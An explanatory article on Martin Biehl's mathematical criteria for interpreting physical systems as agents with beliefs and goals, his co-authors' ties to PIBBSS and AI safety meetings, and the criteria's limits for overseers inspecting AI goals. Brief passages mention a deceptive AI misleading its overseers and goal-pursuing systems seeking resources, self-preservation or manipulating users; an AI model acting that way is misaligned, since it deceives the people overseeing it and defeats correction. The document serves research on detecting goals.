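# Martin Biehl's work on agency and its links to PIBBSS and AI safety

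## Who is Martin Biehl, and what connects them to PIBBSS and AI safety?

Martin Biehl is a researcher at Cross Labs, part of the Tokyo company Cross Compass, who studies when an observer can justifiably describe a physical system as an agent. An agent is, roughly, something that acts on beliefs in pursuit of goals. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, ask a closely related question about those systems. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation since renamed Principles of Intelligence, brings scientists from other disciplines into AI safety.

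Biehl's documented links to PIBBSS and to AI safety meetings are indirect, through co-authors, some of whom presented work close to Biehl's to these audiences. Biehl's own recorded talks and projects are about agency in general.

### From patterns on a grid to agents with beliefs

Physics models the universe as a set of possible states plus a law that determines everything that happens. An agent has to be able to make something happen, and it is hard to see how any part of such a universe could. In the 2015 conference paper *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Daniel Polani and Biehl approached this problem by asking which sequences of partial observations might look like agency to a passive observer with a memory. They defined measures of apparent action and apparent goal-directedness, but set aside the question of what distinguishes an agent as an individual thing.

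Biehl took that up in a doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents* (2017). The thesis studies finite multivariate Markov chains, which are collections of variables that change together over time according to fixed probabilities. One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same rule. The rule doesn't single out any part of the grid as an entity, so Biehl needed a criterion for what counts as one. Biehl proposed that a pattern spread over space and time is an entity when every part of it makes every other part more probable. Biehl divides the pattern into parts and calculates how well integrated it is relative to that division ("specific local integration"), then takes the lowest score across all possible divisions ("complete local integration"). A pattern therefore scores low if there is even one way to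 divide it into poorly connected parts.

The usual formal model of an agent, the perception-action loop, assigns one fixed set of variables to the agent and another to its environment. Biehl argued that this is too restrictive. For example, a glider in the Game of Life, a well-known cellular automaton, is a small shape that travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. Biehl defined action and perception for any chosen set of entities, showed that the definitions generalise those of the perception-action loop, and applied them to very simple chains of two variables. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, by Biehl and Polani, presents the same approach. On that paper, Biehl was affiliated with Hertfordshire and Araya, a Tokyo company that later co-hosted an alignment conference.

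Biehl's work with Nathaniel Virgo, then at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) in Tokyo, instead starts with a system whose boundary is already drawn. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), by Virgo, Biehl and Simon McGregor, introduced the interpretation map, a function that assigns a belief to each internal state of a system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Biehl and Virgo, added goals and actions using POMDPs, a standard model of choosing actions for reward when the state of the world is hidden. The 2022 paper explicitly leaves open how to find such a system in a universe that contains everything, which is close to the problem of the thesis.

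Much of this research belonged to a project that Biehl and Virgo led from 1 November 2021 to 31 July 2024, with funding from the John Templeton Foundation, a US philanthropy. In their summary for ELSI's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, they proposed to map systematically how a physical system's properties constrain the ways it can be interpreted as an agent. They also wanted a theory of how complex agents arise from simpler components, since brains and most machine-learning agents have that structure. They expected the benefits to include "better artificial agents" and firmer foundations for machine learning and neuroscience. They did not list safety among their aims. GoodAI, an AI company, also gave a grant towards the 2022 paper.

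In 2025, while still at Cross Labs, Biehl extended the approach to control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state, in two papers with Virgo, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects control theory's idea of an internal model with belief updating. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to any agent that succeeds at a regulation task, though the beliefs may be trivial.

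### Why alignment researchers ask which systems have goals

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers train a system by rewarding certain behaviour, but the goal it ends up with may not match the reward. In a talk abstract for an October 2024 workshop at the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics (BCAM) in Bilbao, Paul Colognese wrote that a deceptive AI agent could mislead its overseers, which would make its behaviour poor evidence of its goals. Colognese therefore asked whether goals are represented in the agent's computations, which overseers could inspect. Looking for a goal inside a machine requires some account of what it means for a machine to have one.

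Agent foundations is the branch of research that tries to supply such accounts, often mathematical ones. In the online discussion *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three researchers use the term broadly, for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. One of them argues for this work on the grounds that most explanations of how misaligned AI could do harm involve agents pursuing goals people don't want them to pursue, and that existing theories of agency are of little use for understanding or avoiding this. The participant also thinks better theories are within reach, mostly because few people have spent much time looking for them, but grants that this claim is more controversial.

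Participants in the same discussion disagree about how close such research has to stay to AI risk. One has seen people become too absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" to connect them with alignment. A commenter thinks agent foundations should study agents as a technical subject in its own right, even though its founders came to it from alignment. The commenter compares the field to climate science, whose practitioners may want to limit climate change but spend their time studying how the climate behaves. Another reader fears that an early focus on narrow alignment problems would make researchers miss surprising facts about agency.

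The subject of Biehl's research fits easily within agent foundations, but the motive fits less easily. The commenter expects people in the field to be there for the sake of alignment, while Biehl and Virgo say they wrote their 2022 paper because of the general question of when a physical system is an agent.

### What PIBBSS does

PIBBSS is best known for a fellowship of about three months, which it has run since 2022. Fellows are typically doctoral or postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics or philosophy, and most work with a mentor from AI alignment. In *Retrospective*, their account of the 2023 round, two of the organisers, Nora and Dusan, explain that the organisers believed many disciplines outside computer science had something useful to contribute to AI safety. They knew of no other programme designed to help people from those disciplines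 enter the field.

PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022, and 18 fellows and 11 mentors in 2023. By the middle of 2026 it had more than 73 alumni, some of them at Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. By then it was also recruiting about 20 researchers for its first winter round, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS also offers longer appointments. It took on its first full-time research affiliates in January 2024, and a year later it was hosting three technical researchers on six-month programmes.

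PIBBSS's most direct link to Biehl's circle is its speaker series. PIBBSS invites people who study intelligent behaviour in any field and explores what their work might mean for AI risk. Earlier guests included Michael Levin, who spoke about the development of biological form as a kind of problem-solving, and Miguel Aguilera, who spoke about neural computation and also organised a seminar that Biehl gave in Bilbao. An invitation is weak evidence that a speaker works on AI safety, because the guests come from such a wide range of fields.

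In a recent post, the organisation calls itself "Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS)", though the fellowship keeps the old name. The Cooperative AI Foundation also uses the new name in *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. PrincInt's recent activities have a strong mathematical side. It advertised two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and it collaborates with another group on a summer fellowship in technical alignment research, according to Iliad's *Announcement*.

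### Colleagues at AI safety events

The earliest dated contact between Biehl's work and AI safety was in November 2022, when a user called "the gears to ascension" posted a link to Biehl and Virgo's paper on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work.

On 11 and 12 March 2023, Araya and the AI safety company Conjecture hosted the Japan Alignment Conference (2023) in Tokyo, a meeting of 30 to 40 people that aimed to connect Japanese AI researchers with alignment researchers from the US and UK. Baltieri's slides for the second day, *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*, sort formal theories of agency into three classes, based on prediction, causality and relations between systems. The relational theories include the "Bayesian interpretation map", which Biehl helped to develop. It is only one entry on one slide, and most of the talk concerns Baltieri's own approach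 to internal models. Baltieri described the motivation for the talk as resting on "limited contact with AI Alignment" and suggested, with a question mark, that agency research and alignment might share an interest in systems with models and goals.

Four months later, the annual artificial life conference, ALIFE 2023, met in Sapporo and included a workshop called "Values in the machine: AI Alignment and A-Life". AI Safety 東京's *ALIFE 2023* (2023), a notice from a Tokyo AI safety group, lists McGregor, Biehl's co-author on the interpretation-map paper, as one of three organisers of the alignment events there. The invited speakers on 28 July were Polani, another of Biehl's co-authors, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored PIBBSS fellows. Nora and Dusan list an alignment workshop at the artificial life conference among PIBBSS's achievements of 2023. PIBBSS co-organised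 that workshop, which was almost certainly the same one, and an alumnus of its fellowship helped to lead it.

The February programme of the PIBBSS speaker series, apparently for 2024, listed Polani on the 16th, on information and its flow as a path towards intelligence, and Virgo on the 19th, on "Mathematical Perspectives on Goals and Beliefs in the Physical World". According to its subtitle, Virgo's talk would extend the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby which holds that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. The 2025 paper by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues is about this extension. In October 2024 Virgo gave a talk in Bilbao on a framework joining interpretation maps to an organism's conditions for survival, and described it as joint work with Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci. Virgo's PIBBSS talk very probably presented an earlier stage of the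 same research, which makes it the closest known connection between PIBBSS and Biehl's ideas.

Baltieri spoke again at the Technical AI Safety conference in Tokyo, on 5 or 6 April 2024. AI Safety 東京's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* reports that 105 people attended in person and that the agenda included artificial life under agent foundations.

### Biehl's own part

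Biehl is not named in the February speaker announcement, among the 2024 fellows in PIBBSS's *Retrospective*, in the published programmes of the Japan Alignment Conference and the Sapporo workshop, or in the partial list of speakers at the 2024 Tokyo conference. This doesn't show that Biehl was absent from the events, and Biehl may well have been in the audience at any of the meetings in Japan.

On 8 November 2023, Biehl gave a seminar at BCAM in Bilbao. According to Biehl's abstract in BCAM's *Interpreting systems as agents* (2023), the aim was to find out when a system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals and as acting on the beliefs to achieve the goals, and how these features relate to the system's internal state. Biehl offers a sufficient condition for one class of systems, regards it as a special case, and hopes to extend it to more kinds of system and interpretation. The abstract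 doesn't mention AI safety or any other application.

Biehl came closer to AI safety a year later, at a three-day workshop on goal-directed behaviour held in the same city in October 2024. Its speakers discussed slime moulds, self-propelled droplets, cell metabolism and the origin of life. On the morning of 17 October, Biehl chaired the session on viability, the study of what an organism needs to stay alive. Colognese gave the last of the workshop's roughly twenty talks the following afternoon, on detecting goals to prevent an AI catastrophe. Biehl did not chair that session.

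One small sign of contact with AI safety appears in a 2025 paper by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues. The paper points out that Conant and Ashby proved less than their title promises, because their proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complicated. It credits earlier blog posts by John Baez and by Wentworth, the alignment researcher who was on the Sapporo programme with Polani, with noticing this. The point is mathematical, and the paper draws no conclusions about AI risk from it.

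## When does Biehl's criterion count a system as an agent?

Biehl's thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, defines an agent as an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals inside a larger system, in this case a Markov chain. An entity is a pattern that is more probable than it would be if its parts were independent, however an observer divides it. Soap bubbles seem to qualify as entities, because half a bubble almost never exists without the other half, so Biehl also needed to define what agents do. An entity acts if a different entity could have been in the same place, with exactly the same surroundings, and then turned out differently at the next step. No observer in those surroundings could have known which would happen. To define perception, Biehl groups an entity's possible surroundings by their effect on what it does next, and treats each group as one perception.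 The thesis doesn't define the pursuit of goals, so its definition of an agent is incomplete.

In the later work with Virgo, an observer already knows where the system ends and how it responds to inputs, and asks whether an interpretation of it as an agent fits. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* likens this to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The observer chooses the interpretation, but whether it fits the system is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

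### Moore machines

The criterion applies to Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set of internal states, a rule that determines its output from its current state alone, and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and input. In Virgo and colleagues' setup, the machine produces an output, receives an input and then changes state at each step.

A Moore machine can describe anything that changes in discrete steps and affects its surroundings through a fixed set of outputs, so a biologist could use one to model an organism. The 2022 criterion also allows some randomness, so the current state and input may determine only the probabilities of the possible next states.

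For example, a machine might have two internal states, A and B. At each step it receives a reading of A or B and moves to the state with the same name, so its state records the last reading. It outputs the name of its current state. This description doesn't mention beliefs or goals.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

To interpret a machine as having beliefs, an observer first chooses a set of hidden states, which are possible states of the outside world that the machine can't observe directly. The observer also needs a model of how the hidden state changes and which readings it produces. The interpretation map then assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states.

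Suppose the hidden state, like the state of the two-state machine, is either A or B. At each step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The reading gives the hidden state just before this possible switch, so the machine's information is always one step out of date. One candidate interpretation map assigns probability 0.9 to the hidden state with the same label as the machine's state.

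The observer's choice of these numbers must satisfy a consistency condition. When a reading moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one obtained by updating the old state's belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In the abstract of the BCAM seminar, Biehl explains that this condition turns the assigned probability distributions into legitimate beliefs.

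The calculation has two steps. Let b(h) be the probability that the old belief gives to hidden state h. Let κ(h′, s | h, a) be the probability, according to the model, that the hidden state goes from h to h′ and produces the reading s when the machine's output is a. The probability of getting both the new hidden state h′ and the reading s is then

J(h′, s) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h)

where Σₕ means adding up the terms for every hidden state h. Once the reading s has arrived, the new belief b′ is

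b′(h′) = J(h′, s) / P(s)

where P(s) is the overall probability of the reading s, which is the sum of J(h′, s) over every h′. Now let ψ(m) be the belief that the interpretation map assigns to machine state m. If the reading s can move the machine from m to m′, then starting from b = ψ(m) must give b′ = ψ(m′). The 2021 paper considers only machines without outputs, so a doesn't appear in its version of the condition. Biehl and Virgo added it in 2022, because what an agent does can change the world it has beliefs about.

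Suppose the two-state machine is in state A, so the old belief gives hidden state A a probability of 0.9, and the next reading is A. This reading means that the hidden state was A a moment ago. The probability of getting this reading and the hidden state still being A is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability of getting it and the hidden state having switched to B is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total probability of the reading is therefore 0.9, and the new belief in A is 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9. The machine stays in state A, to which the map assigns this same belief.

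If the reading is B, the same calculation gives 0.09 for hidden state B and 0.01 for A, out of a total of 0.1. The new belief in B is 0.9, which again matches the belief the map assigns to the machine's new state, B. The cases that start from state B follow by symmetry, so the map is consistent.

A map that assigns 0.5 to each hidden state, whatever state the machine is in, fails for this model because Bayes' rule gives 0.9 after a reading of A. A map that assigns probability 1 to the hidden state shown by the last reading also fails, because the hidden state may have switched since. Since each reading reveals the previous hidden state exactly, the old belief cancels out of the calculation. Earlier readings would add nothing, so a memory of one letter is enough.

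### What the condition allows and rules out

A machine's states don't have to look like probabilities. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* gives the example of a machine that keeps a running total of its inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The observer supposes that the inputs come from one of two sources, one that produces +1 three-quarters of the time and one that produces −1 three-quarters of the time. Every +1 triples the odds in favour of the first source, and every −1 divides them by three. If a total of zero stands for even odds, a total of two stands for odds of nine to one, or a probability of 0.9. The machine only adds and subtracts, but its total always determines the belief that Bayes' rule would give.

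Consistent beliefs can be wrong, because the test uses only the machine's internal workings and the observer's chosen model. Suppose the real hidden state in the two-state example switches half the time. The last reading would then carry no information about the current state, and the machine's output would match that state only half the time. The map would still be consistent, since neither the machine nor the model has changed. The 2021 paper allows this by design, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment might end up in another where the same inferences are mistaken.

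The condition also does not constrain how the system responds to inputs that the model rules out. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero for these inputs, so any new belief is acceptable. The paper illustrates this with a three-state machine. In one state, the map assigns equal probabilities to two hidden states, and in each of the others it assigns certainty to one of them. According to the model, the hidden state never changes and each input reveals it. Once the machine is in a state of certainty, the model rules out any input pointing to the other hidden state. If such an input arrives anyway, the machine can move at random without breaking the condition.

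Randomness is a much bigger problem for inputs that the model does allow. With a finite number of states, the condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If every input can move the machine from any state to any other, even with a tiny probability, the map must assign the same belief to every state. The two-state machine avoids this because a reading of A never leads to state B. But if it recorded the wrong letter one time in a hundred, its states could no longer stand for different beliefs under any model.

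### Adding goals and actions

The 2021 paper counts a machine with a consistent map as a "reasoner" and suggests that one with deliberate actions, and possibly goals, might deserve to be called an agent. Biehl and Virgo took this step in 2022 using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

A POMDP consists of sets of hidden states, actions, and readings, a model κ of the kind already described, and a reward function r(h, a), which gives a number for taking action a when the hidden state is h. Whoever solves a POMDP can't see the hidden state, so they have to choose actions based on a belief about it. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each belief.

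The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over an unlimited future. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If V(b) is the highest expected total that anyone can achieve starting from belief b, then

V(b) = maxₐ { Σₕ b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σₛ P(s) V(b′) }

where maxₐ means taking the largest value over all actions a. The first sum is the expected reward from acting now. The second is the value of the belief b′ that will follow each possible reading s, weighted by the probability of that reading. Both P(s) and b′ come from the Bayes calculation, and both can depend on the action. An optimal policy picks an action that achieves the maximum.

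The criterion combines this with the interpretation map. An observer can interpret a Moore machine as solving a POMDP if two conditions hold:

- The interpretation map assigns consistent beliefs about the POMDP's hidden state, with the machine's inputs as the readings and its outputs as the actions.
- In every internal state m, the machine's output is the action that the optimal policy gives for the belief ψ(m).

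For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is the machine together with such an interpretation. The reward is part of the interpretation only, and the machine never receives it. The criterion therefore doesn't describe how someone trained the machine, and it applies equally to a system that has never had any rewards.

Biehl and Virgo also prove that, given the consistency condition, the policy that is optimal for the beliefs is also optimal for the machine's states. Solving a POMDP involves finding the best action on the assumption that beliefs change according to Bayes' rule. The consistency condition guarantees that the beliefs assigned to the machine change this way, at least for readings that are possible according to the POMDP.

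Suppose the reward is 1 when the two-state machine's output matches the current hidden state and 0 otherwise. In state A, the assigned belief gives hidden state A a probability of 0.9, so an output of A earns 0.9 on average and an output of B earns 0.1. The output doesn't affect the hidden state or later readings, so giving up reward now can't increase reward later. A is therefore the optimal output in state A, and by the same reasoning B is optimal in state B. The machine produces these outputs, so it passes.

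An observer can therefore describe this simple device as an agent whose goal is to guess the hidden state correctly. If someone rewired the display to show the opposite letter, the same beliefs would still be consistent, but each output would earn only 0.1 on average, so the device would fail the test for this reward.

### Biehl and Virgo's own example

A common way to solve a POMDP is to store the belief itself as a list of probabilities, recalculate it after each reading and look up the best action. A machine that does this meets the criterion almost by construction, because its internal state is already a belief and needs no clever interpretation. The criterion extends this idea to machines whose states only stand for beliefs, such as the one-letter memory.

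Biehl and Virgo's example is of the simpler kind. They built a Moore machine from the known solution to a POMDP that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two possible readings. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpretation map treats as the probability of the first hidden state. Each reading updates the number using a fixed formula, and the machine switches from one output to the other when the number crosses 0.1188.

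Sondik's problem is harder than guessing a letter because the actions influence both how the hidden state changes and how informative the readings are. The best action may bring less reward now but lead to a better position later. Biehl and Virgo use the example to prove that machines meeting their criterion exist. The example is weaker evidence that the criterion would help anyone recognise an unfamiliar agent, since they started from the solution and built the machine to match.

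### A sufficient condition for one kind of agent

The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a machine that doesn't meet it may still be an agent in some other sense. For example, it might update its beliefs only approximately or have a goal that is hard to express as a sum of rewards. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* anticipates similar consistency conditions for approximate updating, and probably for standards of reasoning that aren't Bayesian.

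In 2025, Virgo and colleagues worked out one alternative for systems without randomness. They define a belief as a set of states the environment might be in, with no probabilities attached. After each output and reading, the observer works out which states are still possible according to the model. The belief assigned to the machine's next state must include all of them. It can also include others, which amounts to discarding information the machine no longer needs.

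Goals are also represented differently, by a second map that assigns each machine state a set of acceptable environment states. Under this interpretation, the machine succeeds if every environment state that its assigned belief treats as possible is acceptable. For at least one machine state, the belief must treat some environment state as possible, since otherwise the machine would pass this test trivially. For a thermostat, the acceptable states might be those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. Any output that keeps the room in that range is good enough, whereas the 2022 criterion accepts an output only if no other would earn more reward.

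## What can the criterion tell alignment researchers, and where does it fall short?

Biehl and Virgo chose the assumptions behind their criterion to make a precise definition possible, not because they found them realistic. They don't propose any use for the criterion in AI alignment.

Researchers could use the criterion to check claims about an AI system's goals, as part of the kind of internal inspection that Colognese discussed in Bilbao. An overseer who suspects a system of pursuing a particular goal could express that goal as a reward function, choose a model of the world and an interpretation map, and check whether the system's internal dynamics fit. Biehl and Virgo say that such a check is possible in principle for any given machine and POMDP. A failed check shows that the system isn't pursuing that goal in exactly that way, but a successful one is less informative because the same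 system may fit other goals equally well.

### Comparison with *Discovering Agents*

In November 2022, the LessWrong user the gears to ascension posted a link to Biehl and Virgo's paper, which they had found through the research search engine Semantic Scholar. It was the only paper listed there as citing *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. The poster thought the approach looked like "a promising refinement" and asked for other readers' opinions. One reader, Shmi, asked whether it made any testable predictions, such as whether worms or a phone's navigation app are agents. The poster replied with a note to work it out later, and the discussion ended there.

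Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They want such a definition because they worry that a system that pursues a goal competently could do harm in situations its designers didn't anticipate, or could seek resources and self-preservation as a means to its goal.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left only 30%. If experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left.

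Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. An experimenter changes one rule of the situation at a time, such as how slippery the ice is, and checks whether the rule behind any choice changes in response. To distinguish a goal from a means, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its later effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position is only a means.

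The two definitions give different results for simple objects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. Under Biehl and Virgo's criterion, the rock is a machine with one state and one output. It passes if the observer attributes to it an unchanging belief and a reward for blocking water. Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and others, for allowing accidental successes like this, and the same objection applies to Biehl and Virgo's criterion.

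They also exclude a thermostat, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a training process that rewards an AI system counts as an agent, while the finished policy usually doesn't, because it no longer adapts. Biehl and Virgo note that their criterion differs in ignoring how a system came about. Their criterion is therefore better suited to an overseer who can examine only the finished system.

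*Discovering Agents*, however, has the stronger record of practical use. Researchers have worried that recommendation systems might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not work if developers build the user model from past clicks, because the predictions then depend on how people react to recommendations, and the system's policy can adapt to those reactions.

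Their method has limitations too. The experimenter must be able to alter the rules of the situation, and the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the real goal, the procedure labels the causes of that goal as the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly objects that the mouse counts as an agent in a model that represents the rules as variables, but not in an otherwise equivalent model that leaves them out. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

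### One machine, many goals

The two-state machine described earlier stores the last reading, A or B, and outputs its name. Under one interpretation, its goal is to guess the hidden state correctly, assuming that this state stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9.

Now suppose the observer's model gives the hidden state only a 0.1 probability of persisting. After a reading of A, the hidden state is probably B, so the interpretation map must assign machine state A a probability of 0.9 for hidden state B. The map is consistent, by the same calculation as before. If the reward is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, then in state A an output of A earns 0.9 on average and an output of B earns 0.1. By symmetry, B is the best output in state B. The machine therefore meets the criterion again, this time as an agent that tries to guess wrong.

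Virgo, Biehl and McGregor accept this kind of ambiguity in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They say that a machine can have several interpretations and that its dynamics alone can't show which is correct. This is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to know whether a system is trying to help or harm.

The observer could narrow the options by requiring the beliefs to fit the real environment. Successive readings match 90% of the time under the first model and only 10% under the second, so a long enough record of readings would rule out at least one model. But this requirement would also exclude agents with false beliefs, which the three authors deliberately included. Alignment researchers have reason to include them too, since a system trained in one setting and used in another may carry over mistaken beliefs.

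Even a correct model leaves much of the goal undetermined. Suppose the hidden state really does persist with probability 0.9, and the reward is 1 for correctly naming A but 5 for correctly naming B. In state A, an output of A earns 0.9 on average and an output of B earns 0.5, so the machine's behaviour is still optimal. It stays optimal for any reward for B between 1/9 and 9. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* leaves open whether wider context, such as evidence of what a device's designer intended, could settle such questions. Such evidence wouldn't help in alignment, where the designer's intention is known and the question is whether the system's goal matches it.

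Some interpretations reveal almost nothing about the machine. A constant reward makes every output optimal, so the two-state machine can also be interpreted as an agent with no preferences. If the hidden state never changes and the readings carry no information about it, a single fixed belief is consistent for any machine.

Another construction works for every machine without randomness. The hidden state is the state of an imaginary copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and the model treats those inputs as random. The interpretation map takes each state of the machine to certainty that the copy is in that state. This belief is consistent because the machine and its copy always change together. If the reward is 1 for the output that goes with the copy's state and 0 for any other, the machine behaves optimally. Biehl and Virgo allow this, since they don't require hidden states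 or rewards to exist physically.

This gives a disappointing answer to Shmi's question. If the navigation app runs without randomness, it counts as an agent, but so does every other deterministic program. A testable claim would have to specify the app's beliefs and goal, for example that it minimises expected travel time given its beliefs about traffic.

Virgo and colleagues illustrate the problem of trivial interpretations with a doorstop, which achieves its "goal" of holding a door open just by being there. Under their 2025 definitions, an observer can attribute a belief about the surroundings to the doorstop, but the belief never changes, and they doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They think the difference lies in how closely a system's states are intertwined with those of its environment, but they don't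 define a measure of this. Among other future work, they suggest scoring interpretations numerically to give an observer grounds for preferring one to another. An overseer would need something like this before treating a match as evidence of a particular goal.

### Exact reasoning and full knowledge

Every machine without randomness meets the criterion for some POMDP, but a little randomness can make a machine fail it for all of them. If the two-state machine occasionally makes a recording error, both its states must stand for the same belief, as noted earlier. A policy gives only one action for each belief, but the machine still has two different outputs, so it can't meet the criterion for any POMDP.

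The criterion also rules out small errors in decision-making. If the machine that Biehl and Virgo built from Sondik's problem switched outputs at 0.12 instead of 0.1188, it would lose very little reward, but it would no longer count as solving the same problem. Training a neural network usually produces behaviour that is only approximately optimal, so an exact test would reject many goals that an overseer could reasonably attribute to the network.

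The observer also has to know everything that happens in the system at the physical level, which Biehl and Virgo call "admittedly a strong assumption". This assumption is more plausible for AI systems than for worms, because developers have a complete description of their software. Biehl and Virgo add that Moore machines are general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

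Having the description doesn't make the check feasible, though, because the condition must hold for every combination of state and input. A language model's next step can depend on all the text in its context. Even a text of 1,000 symbols, each with two possible values, would have about 10³⁰¹ possible versions.

### Success instead of optimality

In their two 2025 papers, Biehl, Virgo, Baltieri and Capucci study systems that succeed at a control task, whether or not they do so optimally. One paper concerns the internal model principle from control theory, which holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that counteracts disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. Baltieri and colleagues prove that whenever a controller has a model in this sense, an observer can also attribute consistent beliefs to it, in the form of sets of possible states.

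These beliefs are rudimentary because they change over time to track the environment but don't depend on the controller's observations. A timer that switches on street lamps at dusk is a rough example, since it tracks daylight without sensing it. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that control theory's notion of a model is a special case of theirs, and too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

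They also criticise the principle's assumptions. One is that the controller stops responding to the system it controls once that system reaches a target state. This fails if noise keeps pushing the system away from its target. Another, which they find hard to justify, is that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else. They show that without this second assumption, the controller still models the whole arrangement, including itself. The paper makes interpretation maps more widely applicable, but it does little about the limits that matter to an overseer, partly because it assumes that the controller can fully observe the system it controls.

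Virgo and colleagues go further in their good regulator theorem. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent succeeds if there is some collection of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in a given state, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the collection. For example, if a thermostat's heating state appears in the collection only with temperatures from 19°C to 22°C, the thermostat "believes" the room is in that range while it is heating.

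Because the agent and environment stay within the collection, these beliefs always update consistently. The theorem also works in reverse. If an observer can attribute to the agent consistent beliefs about the real environment, and the agent's goal is satisfied according to those beliefs, the agent can succeed from a suitable starting point.

This relaxes the requirement of strict optimality, since any successful agent qualifies. The theorem guarantees an interpretation in which the agent's model matches the real environment, but also allows others in which it doesn't. It can't be used to discover a system's goal, because the observer supplies the goal by deciding which combinations are good. The observer also has to know how the environment behaves, which the 2022 criterion doesn't require. Virgo and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to systems with randomness.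 They suggest that it could provide theoretical groundwork for machine learning research that extracts models of the world from trained agents.

### Beliefs inside transformers

Other researchers have looked for beliefs in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by processes with hidden states. Because they had chosen the processes, they could calculate the belief that Bayes' rule gives after any sequence. Two of the five authors listed PIBBSS as an affiliation.

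For one process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity, a list of 64 numbers, to these beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fractal disappeared.

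Each belief in that process corresponds to a different prediction, so it can't show whether the network represents anything beyond its next prediction. A second process can, because several of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The R² for distances between predictions was only 0.31.

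Like Biehl's interpretation map, the fitted map takes an internal state and gives a belief that should follow Bayes' rule. But the fitted map is approximate, and the researchers already knew the process, so they didn't have to choose between rival models of the world.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six openly available language models and 40 processes. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters to read, with no training on the processes. Linear maps again recovered the beliefs, and the best R² for each pair of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the representation of one belief with that of another, the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief.

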